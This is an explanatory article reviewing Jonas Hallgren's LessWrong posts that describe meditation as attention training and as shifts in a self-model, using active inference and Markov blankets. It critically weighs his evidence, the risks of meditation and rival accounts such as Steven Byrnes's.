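# Jonas Hallgren's LessWrong posts on meditation, agency and self-models

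## Who Jonas Hallgren is and which posts are at issue

Jonas Hallgren is an AI safety researcher who studies how groups of agents coordinate, whether they are people, AI systems or a mixture. He is co-director of Equilibria Network, which builds simulations for testing coordination mechanisms such as voting systems and markets before anyone relies on them, and is affiliated with Uppsala University in Sweden. Since 2021 he has also written on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. A handful of his posts explain meditation in terms from cognitive science, and others apply much the same terms to AI.

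On his own site Hallgren compares individual agents to trees and game theory to the study of how trees interact, and says he is interested in the forest. He draws on game theory, active inference, computational social science and category theory, and would rather look for places where they fit together than reduce everything to one of them. His published thesis, *Red Teaming Democracy*, simulates democratic institutions under attack, with language models as the agents. Before that he did a good deal of organising, which included announcing a course with Callum McDougall in 2022 to teach newcomers to write clear summaries of alignment research. He knows meditation as a practitioner, and by January 2024 he counted four years of "mechanistic investigation" into it.

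Hallgren's first claim about meditation is that it trains attention, because the meditator learns to control which sensations and thoughts take up a limited mental space. His second is that it loosens the assumptions a mind uses to work out what it is, so the line between self and world can move. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend. They have a reason to care about the second claim, because a system that plans needs some representation of what it can affect, and Hallgren has argued in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that building AI agents will lead to AIs with self-models.

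### The posts

The attention claim comes from *Reprograming the Mind* (January 2024), a long practical post with daily routines. Hallgren set out the claim about the self a year later in *Meditation insights as phase shifts in your self-model*, which takes only about three minutes to read. Two posts from 2023, *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy* and *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms*, already use some of the vocabulary. He also keeps a Shortform page, LessWrong's place for notes too short to be posts. The points in the table are LessWrong's weighted votes. The counts for the two meditation posts come from LessWrong's *Meditation* page, and the rest come from the site's list of Hallgren's posts.

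| Post | Date | Subject | Points | Comments | Counts read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy* | 22 Feb 2023 | Power-seeking in the terms of active inference | 21 | 10 | 30 May 2025 |
| *Respect for Boundaries* | 9 May 2023 | Boundaries as a basis for cooperation | 9 | 3 | 30 May 2025 |
| Shortform | 11 Oct 2023 | Short notes | 3 | 14 | 30 May 2025 |
| *Reprograming the Mind* | 11 Jan 2024 | Meditation and attention | 34 | 3 | 13 May 2026 |
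| *Meditation insights* | 7 Jan 2025 | Meditation and the boundary of the self | 15 | 3 | 13 May 2026 |

Both meditation posts gained two points and no comments between May 2025 and May 2026. Their totals are modest for the subject. On the same LessWrong page, the Steven Byrnes post that Hallgren was answering in 2025 has 78 points and 14 comments, and Kaj Sotala's 2018 attempt to explain enlightenment in non-mysterious terms has 244 points and 140 comments. Hallgren was also not the first on the site to connect meditation to active inference. A user called Sturb did so at length in March 2024, in a post that has 53 points. Points measure approval and are weak evidence of accuracy. The comment counts matter more, because with only three comments on each post, few readers have publicly tested either one.

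In a later post, *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?*, Hallgren compares the way minds and neural networks form concepts to the growth of a crystal. *Crystals in NNs* is its technical companion. Hallgren posted *A Phylogeny of Agents* in August 2025 and *Cancer; A Crime Story* that November on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people interested in doing good effectively. They received 6 and 8 points there, respectively, and no comments. Hallgren also wrote a 2026 LessWrong post about how people on the site tend to think about Buddhism.

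### The ideas he borrows

Hallgren uses five terms that he explains briefly or not at all, and the posts are hard to follow without them.

A *generative model* is an internal model that predicts what one will sense, and that the mind corrects when the predictions fail. For example, someone predicts that a milk carton she bought yesterday will be heavy, but a flatmate has drunk most of it, so her arm shoots upward when she lifts it. Her *prior* is what she expected before she lifted the carton. Suppose she was 90% sure it was full, and that a full carton feels light 2% of the time and a nearly empty one 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance that the carton is full falls to 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 16%. If she had been 99.9% sure at first, she would still be about 95% sure after lifting the same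 light carton. A strong prior can survive evidence that would overturn a weaker one, and this seems to be what Hallgren has in mind when he describes meditation as "loosening your generative priors over what your self is".

*Active inference* is the theory that agents reduce prediction error in two ways, by changing their beliefs and by acting on the world. A man who expects to be comfortable at home finds himself shivering. He can conclude that the heating is off, or he can put on a jumper, and either response narrows the gap between what he predicts and what he feels. The theory expresses this with a quantity called free energy:

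F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log p(o)

Here o is what the agent senses, s is the hidden state of the world that caused it, p is the agent's generative model and q(s) is its current belief about s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term shrinks as the belief gets closer to what the evidence supports. The second is large when the sensation is improbable under the model, and for a fixed model only a different sensation, such as the one the jumper produces, will lower it. The whole expression is the free energy in the title of Hallgren's 2023 post on power-seeking.

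A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. For example, a restaurant's cook and diners might have contact only through a hatch, with order slips going in and plates coming out. Anyone who knew everything that passed through the hatch would learn nothing more about the cook by listening to the diners. The slips correspond to the senses and the plates to actions. In symbols, with i for the inside, e for the outside and b for the blanket, p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) × p(e | b). The definition applies to a cell as well as to a person, and it doesn't require the system to have any idea of itself.

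That further ingredient is the *self-model*, a mind's working picture of what it is, where it ends and what it can do. A driver who borrows a van might scrape a gatepost because her self-model still has the width of her own car. After a week, she stops scraping things. The example shows the feature Hallgren needs, that the felt edge of the self can move with experience while the body stays the same.

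Hallgren's post on attention uses *global workspace theory*. The theory holds that many mental processes run at once and compete for a limited space, whose contents are sent to the whole mind. For example, a guest at a noisy party ignores the conversation behind him until someone in it says his name. His name enters the space and becomes available to movement, memory and speech together, so he turns round, recognises the voice and starts preparing an answer. Hallgren illustrates the theory with an amphitheatre and recommends the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's book *Consciousness and the Brain* for the details.

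The vocabulary is also used outside LessWrong. In Asterisk's *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, one of the researchers behind the "beautiful loop" theory of consciousness sets out three conditions for explaining consciousness within active inference. The first is the simulation of a unified model of reality, which he explains through priors. Hallgren uses the vocabulary much more loosely. In the 2025 post he calls active inference and Markov blankets mathematical tools, then leaves out the mathematics and uses an everyday example. Neither meditation post contains an equation. He uses the terms as a way to talk about meditation, so readers can accept or reject what he says about it without deciding whether active inference is a good theory of the brain.

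### Where the ideas come from

Hallgren credits his influences openly. Kaj Sotala's *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of LessWrong posts that treats the mind as a collection of interacting parts, prompted him to practise seriously. He had meditated for ten minutes a day for two years before he read Sotala and moved to the longer programme in *The Mind Illuminated*, a manual by the meditation teacher Culadasa. He took the view that awakening is a change in the mind's model of itself from Steven Byrnes's series *Intuitive Self-Models*. In this change, the model stops including the homunculus, the intuitive inner "someone" who seems to do one's thinking and choosing. Hallgren added the idea of a shifting boundary. One of his meditation teachers gave him the saying "Your attitude changes the circumstances", which he turned into the claim that a self-model filters what a person can notice.

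These influences overlap. *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE* (Byrnes, 2024) lists Loch Kelly's book *Shift into Freedom* and Sotala's posts among its main sources. PNSE, or persistent non-symbolic experience, is a research label for the lasting states that people often call awakening or enlightenment. Hallgren also recommends Kelly's book and credits Sotala. His stated agreement with Byrnes's core framework is therefore some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than if the two had reached it from separate reading. Byrnes also relied on a 2020 paper about PNSE and on conversations with people who report having experienced awakening.

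Hallgren describes his AI safety beliefs as a mix of those of Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, both AI safety researchers, and "Def/Acc", short for defensive accelerationism, the view that people should speed up protective technologies in particular. Critch has his own formal account of boundaries between agents, and Hallgren warns in the 2025 post that he uses Markov blankets differently from Critch.

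### How sure he is, and how much Claude writes

Hallgren states his confidence differently from post to post. In *Reprograming the Mind* he quantifies one prediction, giving "80% certainty" that someone who properly follows *The Mind Illuminated* for 45 minutes a day over three months will notice a major difference. He bases this on his own experience and that of most of the friends he has persuaded to try it. He calls meditation an "n=1 science", in which each person has to run the experiment personally. He links two studies on focus and says they are not evidence for his claims, though he believes they are "supporting evidence", a distinction that is hard to make sense of. *Meditation insights as phase shifts in your self-model* gives no number. Hallgren introduces its thesis with "I propose" and supports it with everyday examples and his teacher's saying, without citing any studies.

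By the time of the crystals posts, Hallgren had a system of labels for how confident he was in a post. He labels *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?* "Internally Verified", which means that he thinks most of the claims are correct, with an average certainty of 60–75%; he did the verifying himself. *Crystals in NNs* gets the weaker label "Exploratory" because he is confident about the spectral graph theory (the study of networks through the eigenvalues of their matrices) and its use in machine learning, where he had spent about a year, but unsure of the rest, especially the physics.

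In the same labels, Hallgren discloses how he works with language models. He produced the main crystals post by running simulated scenarios with Claude, Anthropic's model, and then directing the results towards a text. In a footnote, he explains that comments about people's use of language models had irritated him, and that he now labels his effort so that readers can judge whether a post is likely to be "slop". On his own site, he says he wrote his research drafts with the help of language models and calls them "systematically overconfident". That warning covers only the drafts, but the LessWrong posts may well have the same fault.

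In a comment written when LessWrong set out its policy on AI-assisted writing (collected on the page *All of Jonas Hallgren's Comments + Replies*), Hallgren estimates that Claude is "around 40-50% of my thinking process". He compared two of his comments from a single thread: one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and one he wrote alone had 1. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, replied that he thought the unaided comment was better and that he might plausibly have given a warning for the other. One pair of comments is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to rely on vote counts as a sign of quality.

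In another exchange, Hallgren asked Byrnes a question about AI alignment, first in his own short version and then in a longer one he credited to "the better half of me (Claude)". Byrnes said he didn't understand the comment and asked for concrete cases, so Hallgren tried again with examples from reinforcement learning. The first of the two meditation posts credits an image generator for a picture of an amphitheatre, but neither has a note about language models, so readers can't tell whether Claude helped with the wording.

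## Meditation as training of attention

*Reprograming the Mind* is the longer of Hallgren's two meditation posts. Its claims are also easier to test, because he predicts a change that other people could measure.

### How attention works in his model

Hallgren calls anything that competes for attention a module, including an itchy toe, hunger, the breath, a thought or an idea. Modules take up room in an attentional space of limited size, which is his version of the workspace in global workspace theory. The fewer modules there are in the space, the more of it each one can fill. He uses this to explain what people call deep work or hyperfocus, where one topic takes up nearly all the room, so little else can interrupt.

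A person can therefore improve her focus by enlarging the space or by keeping distractions out of it. Hallgren thinks its size depends mainly on neurotransmitters, but he uses alertness and interest as everyday stand-ins. Alertness is how much energy someone has, and interest is how much of that energy she puts into the topic. He recommends sleep, exercise and diet, in that order, to improve alertness, and meditation to keep distractions out.

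Hallgren's diagrams have no numbers, but adding some reveals an assumption. Suppose the space holds 10 units. A translator's text takes up 6, and hunger and a worrying email take up 2 each. If she keeps the email out, the text can have 8. If a good night's sleep enlarges the space to 15 and the distractions stay the same size, the text gets 11. But if the distractions grow too and still fill 40% of the space, the text gets 9 and she is proportionally as distracted as before. Hallgren's argument therefore requires the extra room to go mostly to the chosen task. Interest could have this effect, since it favours one topic, but he doesn't explain why alertness would.

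### What the two kinds of meditation train

In focused attention meditation, the meditator tries to keep her attention on the breath. When a plan for lunch comes up, she notices it and goes back to the breath. Hallgren thinks this works in two ways. Resources she uses to attend to the breath are unavailable to other modules, and more and more "sub-minds", the semi-independent parts of a mind, settle on the breath as the object of attention. With practice she notices distractions early enough to ignore them, and she can use the same skill when working on a report or a proof.

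Hallgren also writes that the breath helps the space expand by filling the mind, so he credits one exercise with both of his routes to better focus, expanding the space and keeping distractions out. Someone who finds it easier to concentrate after a few months can't tell which route was responsible, but a memory test might separate them. If the space has grown, she should be able to hold more items in mind even in a silent room, whereas if she has only become better at ignoring distractions, she should improve mainly when there are some to ignore.

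Once a meditator is good at this, Hallgren suggests switching from the breath to loving-kindness, which means deliberately cultivating goodwill. He expects it to train attention equally well and to make people more likely to cooperate, which should make those around them more supportive. He offers no evidence for the social effect.

The other exercise is what Hallgren calls open-minded meditation and researchers usually call open monitoring. The meditator picks no object and watches whatever appears. Hallgren says the meditator gradually becomes sensitive to smaller modules, much as someone floating on the sea begins to feel the currents under the waves. A student who believes that statistics bores her might notice a flicker of embarrassment each time she opens the textbook. That would be useful to know, since she can't deal with a distraction she hasn't noticed. But suggestion can also produce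 such observations, because a person who has read that people have small hidden urges will probably find some.

### Creativity and the two-hour walk

Hallgren treats creativity as connecting distant ideas. He thinks it happens more often when the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is especially active when the mind wanders, takes over. Modules then move faster and mix more, which produces unusual combinations. But a wandering mind often drifts to unrelated things, such as dinner or an old argument. His solution, which resembles a technique in the appendix of *The Mind Illuminated*, is to anchor one problem in the attentional space and let everything else move around it. The meditator admits only thoughts related to the problem.

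Hallgren does this on two-hour walks in nature and finds it especially helpful for technical problems. Suppose a programmer has a server that crashes every few nights, and she walks with the crash as her anchor. She thinks of an unanswered message and lets the thought go. A church clock then strikes and reminds her of things that happen on a schedule. She keeps that thought because it bears on the crash, and it occurs to her that two scheduled backups might overlap on the nights the server crashes. In Hallgren's terms, the walk supplied a new module, which combined with the anchor, and her trained attention kept the message from taking over. He reports that 40 minutes to an hour of walking this way usually brings up interesting thoughts, and he calls the practice "black swan or unknown unknown farming".

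He points to psychology research that links walks and cluttered rooms to creativity, and reasons that both put more sensations into the space. At most, this research supports the idea that mixing helps. It doesn't show whether trained attention adds anything, because people who have never meditated go for walks too. Researchers could test this by training a random half of a group of beginners, sending everyone on the same walk with the same problem, and giving the answers to a marker who doesn't know who had the training.

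### The three-month test

Hallgren's main evidence for the training is the three-month trial of *The Mind Illuminated* that underlies his 80% prediction. He invites readers to run the trial themselves, which takes about 68 hours at 45 minutes a day. He compares expecting results from less practice to expecting muscles from ten push-ups a day. He calls meditation "truly a Bayesian approach" because each person gathers their own evidence.

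Hallgren puts the chance that someone would notice a major difference at 80% if meditation improves attention, but he doesn't give the chance if it has no effect on attention. Bayes' rule requires both. If a reader is 50% sure that meditation works, and 10% of people would report a major difference even if it didn't, a good result should raise her confidence to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 89%. If half of people would report one anyway, her confidence should rise only to about 62%.

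The less favourable figure is plausible. Someone who has given up 68 hours hopes to see a benefit. People also tend to start such programmes when they are unhappy with their concentration, and some of them would have recovered without help. The effect of meditation is also hard to separate from that of other habits. In the mornings, Hallgren takes a cold shower and meditates for an hour, the first half in front of a light pad, before four hours of deep work. He credits the light with boosting his focus, so even he can't easily tell how much of a good morning is due to the meditation.

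A disappointing result is hard to interpret as well. The prediction covers only people who follow the manual "properly", and Hallgren adds that anyone who makes a whole-hearted attempt "with the right view" will see results. If a reader notices nothing, the wrong view could always be the reason. Limiting the prediction to people who follow the manual properly also affects what a beginner should expect. If half of beginners keep it up and 80% of those succeed, a beginner's chance of success is 40%.

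One person can sometimes run a rigorous experiment on themselves. LessWrong's *Meditation* page lists two by the user niplav, who ran self-blinded randomised trials of caffeine and of L-theanine, a compound found in tea. The experimenter takes a capsule without knowing whether it holds the drug or a placebo, and later compares the drug days with the placebo days. Meditation can't be blinded this way, because people know when they are meditating. If the training lasts, as Hallgren expects, a month without meditation also won't return the mind to its untrained state for comparison.

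A reader can replace her impression with a score. In one common test of attention, digits appear on a screen for several minutes and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. Her errors before and after the three months would be better evidence than a feeling of sharpness. But people also improve at tests by repeating them, so researchers need a second group, randomly assigned to spend the same 45 minutes a day on something that seems equally likely to help, such as relaxation exercises.

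The groups would have to be fairly large. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores ordinarily vary), and about 400 in each to have the same chance of detecting an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation. Hallgren doesn't say how many friends his prediction is based on.

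Even a successful trial might find a much smaller effect than Hallgren predicts. If scores follow a bell curve and meditation raises them by a fifth of a standard deviation, a randomly chosen meditator will outscore a randomly chosen non-meditator only about 56% of the time. Reaching 80% would take an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations. Hallgren predicts that most meditators will notice the effect, but they could easily miss a real but small one. He labels one of the two studies he links "Brain Efficiency", but a change in brain activity wouldn't by itself show that anyone had become better at paying attention.

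### Pushing thoughts away

One of the three commenters on the post objected that *The Mind Illuminated* can strengthen the habit of fighting with oneself about what one should be doing. The commenter would translate "concentration" as "tranquility" or "collectedness", and would choose an object that feels obviously worthwhile, such as peace or kindness. The commenter also recommended taking obstacles apart and incorporating them instead of suppressing them. Hallgren replied that this was a fair point. He said that in his experience the manual's method does build concentration, but that a more holistic approach from the beginning might avoid the associated problems.

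Hallgren describes attention training mostly as pushing modules away, which in his own model leaves their strength unchanged. If a man keeps remembering an unpaid bill while he follows his breath, he can push the thought away repeatedly, but it will probably return whenever his effort lapses. If he works out that he is avoiding the bill because he is ashamed of the debt, the thought may lose its force. Hallgren's account allows for this, since he also writes of convincing sub-minds to attend to the breath, but he doesn't explain how to convince one that has a legitimate complaint.

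The remaining comment was about non-sleep deep rest, a guided practice of lying still that Hallgren does for 30 to 40 minutes in the afternoon. The commenter noted that it isn't clear whether the practice causes cellular repair or activates the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain during sleep, but said the rest should still reduce stress. This doesn't contradict Hallgren, who had claimed only that the practice restores his energy and lets him nap.

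### Teachers and risks

Hallgren's warnings are about the later stages. He advises readers to follow *The Mind Illuminated* until about chapter 7 and then contact a teacher, so that they don't "go down a bad path" and risk spiritual bypassing, which means using spiritual practice to avoid a personal problem. For example, a man whose marriage is failing might use the calm he gets from meditation to put off talking to his wife. Hallgren says that certain books, including *Seeing That Frees*, or material from the meditation app Waking Up, can be enough without a teacher, but he tells anyone who gets three-quarters of the way through *Seeing That Frees* to talk to one. He recommends 45 minutes a day to beginners and doesn't mention psychiatric harm.

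Other writers describe worse problems than bypassing. *I was trying to save the world* (2025), by researchers at McGill and Brown universities, describes delusion-like ideas that Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation reported and how these ideas affected them. Such reports show that these problems occur among meditators. Researchers who wanted to tell a beginner how likely they are would also have to count the meditators who had no trouble, and compare both groups with similar people who never meditated.

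Concern about the dangers of meditation is growing among Buddhists too. In *Meditation Sickness*, a review for the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, Biddlecombe Agsar (2026) described a sourcebook by C. Pierce Salguero as a case for taking those dangers as seriously as the benefits. On LessWrong, Algon's 2025 post *Meditation is dangerous* had 160 points in May 2026, and only two posts on the site's *Meditation* page had more. Hallgren's post had 34. The votes suggest that many of Hallgren's readers would have wanted a fuller warning, though they can't establish how common harm is.

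His advice to find a teacher has some support. According to RNS's *Mindfulness is often presented as a path to calm* (2026), mindfulness can improve health but may not work for everyone, and Buddhist teachings suggest that it matters how people practise and who guides them. One LessWrong user described having hallucinations and dissociation at a retreat and leaving, because nobody there seemed to understand what was happening.

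But a teacher can also contribute to the problem. In 2026 Kyle Hubbard criticised MAPLE, a monastery that combines Buddhist training with a concern for existential risk, as a "high-control group", one that controls much of its members' lives. Goldenberg (2026), in *The Case for MAPLE*, called the harsh criticisms of it "spurious or confused" and defended spiritual training as a remedy for a bias of the mind that perpetuates existential risk. Goldenberg had inside knowledge, having lived there for more than five years and been its head of operations. Goldenberg planned to leave within a few months, and wrote of needing nothing more from MAPLE and of risking future job prospects by defending it. A student who takes Hallgren's advice needs some way to judge a teacher, such as whether people who disagree with the teacher can say so and stay, but Hallgren doesn't offer one.

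### Whether talk about meditation produces knowledge

Some LessWrong users think the site gives meditation far more attention than it deserves. One asked people to keep it off the front page or write about it much less, because the discussion had produced almost no real knowledge. Another pointed out that meditation didn't motivate global workspace theory, predictive processing or neuroscience. That second point applies to Hallgren, who used an existing theory to describe meditation.

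Defenders answer that meditation manuals contain predictions. One practitioner began as a sceptic but then had the vibrating sensations and intense happiness that the books had described, as well as strong sensations at the points along the spine where books place the chakras, the body's supposed energy centres. Another user suspected that the books had created the expectation, and proposed teaching one group the traditional locations and another group different but equally plausible ones. If the second group still felt the chakras in the traditional places, the books would have described something real about people. The practitioner agreed that expectation could explain the locations.

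The same design could test Hallgren's claim about open awareness. An instructor could tell half of a class that the practice uncovers small hidden urges and the other half that it makes the mind quieter. If both halves reported small urges, suggestion would be a much weaker explanation. That result would also answer the critics, because cognitive science hadn't already supplied it.

Hallgren returned to the subject in his 2026 post on Buddhism, prompted partly by discussion of "recent meditation controversies". He recommends a view that he considers healthier and more beneficial than the usual one on LessWrong.

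His attitude to Buddhism had already shifted within *Reprograming the Mind*. He begins by assuring readers that the harmony of mind and body "isn't some mambo jumbo hippie stuff from Buddhism", and presents meditation as a tool for work. In the postscript, he says that focus is no longer his main reason for practising. He has found "profound freedom and peace" and is following Mahamudra, a Tibetan practice in which, as he describes it, everything is already perfect on one level, while on another there is great suffering to relieve. A reader can do the breathing exercises without believing any of this, but she couldn't find out whether Hallgren is right about it by testing her concentration.

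## The self as a boundary of control, and how meditation shifts it

In *Meditation insights as phase shifts in your self-model*, Hallgren discusses what people call awakening, a larger change than learning to concentrate because it alters what a person believes she is. He argues that the mind treats whatever it believes it controls as "self", and that this belief filters out evidence against it. He thinks meditation eventually lets through enough evidence to overturn the belief.

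### The water bottle

Hallgren thinks the core question for a mind's generative model is "Is this under my causal control as defined by my existing ..." His example is a bottle of water on a shop shelf. A shopper who doesn't mean to buy it can't make plans that depend on it, because someone else might take it. If she buys it and takes it home, what happens to it depends mainly on her, and Hallgren calls it "an extended part of you".

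She could already pick the bottle up in the shop, but buying it stops other people from taking it, so she can count on having it tomorrow. Hallgren seems to use "control" to mean that something is reliably available for one's plans. This differs from legal ownership, since a thief who gets the bottle home can also count on having it, while an owner who leaves it in a shared office fridge can't.

The control criterion works less well inside the body. People can't stop their hearts by deciding to, though they can speed them up by running upstairs, and they have even less control over their digestion. Yet most people would count their heart and stomach as part of themselves much sooner than a water bottle. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a rubber hand in time with the participant's own hidden hand. Many participants come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, although they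 can't move it.

Borrowed objects raise the opposite problem. A cyclist on a friend's bike controls it and plans her afternoon around it, but she knows it isn't hers. Hallgren could reply that the bike joins her self-model while she rides, because she has to know how wide it is to get through a gate. That seems right, but then "self" means something closer to "equipment I can use" than to what people lose or find in awakening.

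He could also say that the heart depends mainly on the rest of the body, so anyone who already counts her body as herself will include it. This reply relies on the phrase "as defined by my existing boundaries" at the end of his question, which uses the old boundary to draw the new one. That isn't necessarily a vicious circle, because a mind could start with a small core, add whatever the core controls, and repeat. But Hallgren doesn't explain where the core comes from.

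### Two people spend an afternoon reading

To show how people interpret events in ways that confirm their self-models, Hallgren imagines two people who read all afternoon instead of working. One thinks of herself as someone who struggles with depression, and sees the afternoon as another failure. The other thinks of herself as someone who values "creative recharge", and sees it as rest that helps her work. Each ends the day more convinced of what she already believed. Hallgren concludes that the boundary of the self determines even "what information you're capable of receiving in the first place".

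The example supports a weaker conclusion, because both readers know how they spent the afternoon and differ only in how they interpret it. A better example of lost information would be a woman who enjoys a chapter but by evening can't recall enjoying anything. The example is also no longer about control, since being depressed describes a person and is hardly something she can use the way she can use a bottle.

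Hohwy and Michael (2017) describe a similar loop with a different result. In *Why should any body have a self?*, they ask how a self-model can be accurate if it represents itself. They propose that humans learn from infancy to understand other people by modelling them as agents, and then change themselves to fit those models. For example, a boy whose family calls him the careful one might start checking the locks at night and so become careful, making his self-model accurate by acting on it.

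The loop Hallgren describes runs through perception and can keep a mistaken self-model going. The two loops can also combine. If the first reader expects to fail and stops trying, her gloomy self-model will predict her days rather well. Observing herself more clearly would then confirm the model, and she would have to act differently before she could see any evidence against it.

### How a self-model might flip

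Hallgren says meditation makes "the instrument that you look at yourself through" more sensitive, and that teachers' pointing-out instructions direct it to places where the self-model fails. Given enough evidence, the model changes. The meditator then samples the world differently, which makes "an expanded self" easier to see. He calls these changes phase shifts.

He gives no numbers, so the following example is an illustration and not his. A meditator starts with odds of 99:1 that she is a fixed self who produces her thoughts, against a rival model in which thoughts arise without anyone producing them. She keeps noticing thoughts that appear before she has decided to think them. Suppose each such observation is twice as likely if the rival is right. After n independent observations the odds are

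99 : 2ⁿ

After six observations the odds are 99:64, and after seven they are 99:128, so the rival leads. Suppose instead that her old self-model filters what she notices, so that each observation favours the rival by only 1.1 to 1. The rival then needs 49 observations to lead, because 1.1 to the power of 48 is about 97, just short of 99, and 1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107.

In this example, sharper perception means moving from 1.1 back towards 2, and looser priors mean starting from lower odds. If she began at 9:1, she would need 24 filtered observations or 4 clear ones. The example also fits Hallgren's remark about sampling. If the filter disappears once the rival leads, seven more observations take her to about 138:1 in its favour. After that week, she is surer of the new model than she was of the old one after years.

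But the change in this example is gradual. Between the 48th and 49th filtered observations, her confidence in the rival rises from about 49.5% to 52%, which she would hardly notice. When water freezes, by contrast, a tiny drop in temperature changes its whole structure. A true phase transition in a self-model would need many beliefs that support one another, such as "I choose my thoughts", "I am behind my eyes" and "I am the person who woke up here yesterday", so that losing one leads to losing the rest.

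We might also expect two stable states if she reads ambiguous experiences as slight evidence for whichever model she currently holds. She would then keep that model until something pushed her into the other, and she wouldn't drift back when the push ended. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis, and it would explain why some insights last. It would also complicate Hallgren's phrase "enough evidence", because any amount of ordinary experience would only strengthen the old model, so meditation would first have to change how she interprets it.

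Researchers could distinguish steady accumulation from a phase transition by asking meditators every week how much they feel like the author of their thoughts. The ratings should decline fairly smoothly if the change accumulates steadily, but if it is a phase transition, they should stay flat for long stretches, then drop suddenly and stay low through a break from practice. Memories of a sudden awakening are a poor substitute for weekly ratings because people remember the dramatic day better than the slow months before it.

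### Byrnes's account and Hallgren's addition

Hallgren extends Byrnes's account of the homunculus, which Byrnes renamed the Active Self in January 2026. In *The Active Self*, Byrnes writes that most people treat it as the root cause of their willed thoughts and actions. When someone gets up to make tea, in her ordinary self-model the homunculus decides to do it, and nothing earlier counts as the real cause. She would feel that her free will was under threat if a friend could predict every such decision.

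In *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE*, Byrnes explains how meditation could remove the homunculus. He draws on the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram, who tells students to note each sensation as it arises, including intentions. A student who does this sees that thoughts come from earlier thoughts and circumstances, and gradually attributes fewer of them to the homunculus.

In Byrnes's account, the homunculus normally links awareness to the body, because people imagine a single entity that is aware and also moves the arms and legs. Removing the homunculus also removes this link, so awareness is no more tied to one's own body than to the couch. Byrnes uses this to explain why the teacher Adyashanti compares awakening to looking in a mirror and thinking "Oh, that's me", except that it happens with everything.

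Hallgren, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, accepts that the homunculus disappears but adds that the boundary between self and world also changes, growing "bigger and bigger until finally you just are the present moment". A commenter on Byrnes's post made a related criticism "from the tibetan side", arguing that a person who becomes a detached witness of her anxiety still divides the witness from the anxiety. The commenter saw the path as "more of a loosening of your priors".

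People in PNSE often report controlling nothing, whereas if the self is what one controls, a self that includes everything should seem to control everything. Byrnes quotes a 2020 paper by Jeffery Martin in which some participants described "having no sense of agency or any ability to make a decision", as though they were watching life unfold. A commenter who reports being in PNSE described the change as "this person does the thinking to me" and found no major errors in Byrnes's post.

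These people still act. Martin's participants, for example, included a doctoral student and a senior executive. Byrnes compares the confusion to telling Julius Caesar that Jupiter doesn't make lightning. Caesar would think the speaker was denying that lightning exists, when the speaker only means that it has another cause. So Byrnes can explain why people feel both that they are one with the couch and that nobody is in charge. Hallgren's criterion, taken at face value, explains the first feeling only by predicting the opposite of the second.

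Hallgren can avoid this problem. He writes that the final state lacks "preconceived notions of time, space nor cause and effect", and someone with no notion of cause can't sort the world by what she controls, so the boundary would disappear. This reading fits the reports, and Hallgren calls the growing boundary a metaphor. But on this reading, awakening no longer extends the self the way buying a bottle does, and Byrnes's simpler account explains the end state equally well.

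Both accounts depend on reports that are hard to read literally. Fink points out in *Look who's talking!* that the main evidence for experiences without a self comes from people who say they had such an experience themselves, and some philosophers have suggested that such statements are self-defeating. Byrnes is also cautious, putting his lifetime total of meditation at "several hours". In November 2026 he added a note that the second half of his post is "kinda wrong" and that a new version was coming, but his thesis about the homunculus is in the first half.

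One commenter on Hallgren's post objected to a line near the end that describes the reader as "a point of awareness, coextensive with time and space, deathless", calling it a sleight of hand. He argued that if he puts a bottle on a table and dies, the bottle stays there and his children may go on doing what he taught them, but his brain no longer controls any of it, and the effects gradually fade into noise. He said he could include the noise in his definition of himself, but compared that to being allowed chocolate provided one calls broccoli "chocolate".

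The objection is stronger than it may look, because it uses Hallgren's own criterion. By that criterion, what a dead man has left behind falls outside his boundary, since he no longer controls it. The reply, apparently Hallgren's, concedes that the claim is "strictly not true" from a rational point of view, but says that it is something to experience and that he can't think his way to it.

### Whether Markov blankets are real boundaries

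Hallgren says that active inference and Markov blankets could model this boundary. Researchers disagree about whether a Markov blanket is a real edge in the world or a feature of the modeller's description. Something can be a Markov blanket without being a physical boundary or marking off a self. For example, in a simple weather model where each day depends only on the day before, Tuesday is a Markov blanket between Monday and Wednesday, because if you know Tuesday's weather, also knowing Monday's doesn't help you predict Wednesday's.

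Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had slid from using Markov blankets as a statistical tool to treating them as the physical boundaries of living things. Defenders of the stronger use answer that a cell does keep its inside apart from its surroundings, and that the mathematics describes how. The critics argue that the mathematics alone can't establish that a blanket is a physical boundary, because someone has to choose the variables first, and a different choice can move the blanket or remove it.

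Yon and Corlett's (2022) commentary on that paper, *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*, suggests that people and other animals may represent the boundary between themselves and their worlds in a blanket-like way. This hypothesis is closer to what Hallgren needs. It is about what minds represent, so it could be true even if blankets aren't real boundaries in nature. It also fits Hallgren's bottle example, because buying the bottle changes what the shopper expects without moving the physical boundary of her body.

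The same reading limits what a meditator can learn when her sense of a boundary disappears. She learns that her mind was constructing that sense and can stop. This doesn't show that there is no boundary between her and the couch, because her body, unlike the couch, still regulates its own temperature and needs food.

### "No system can prove itself"

Near the end, Hallgren writes, "No system can prove itself and so no system can be true." He doesn't name the logician Kurt Gödel there, but in a LessWrong comment he saw parallels "on a metaphysical level" between Gödel's incompleteness theorem and dependent origination, the Buddhist teaching that things depend on other things to exist. He described this teaching as the claim that any system is true only if another system is.

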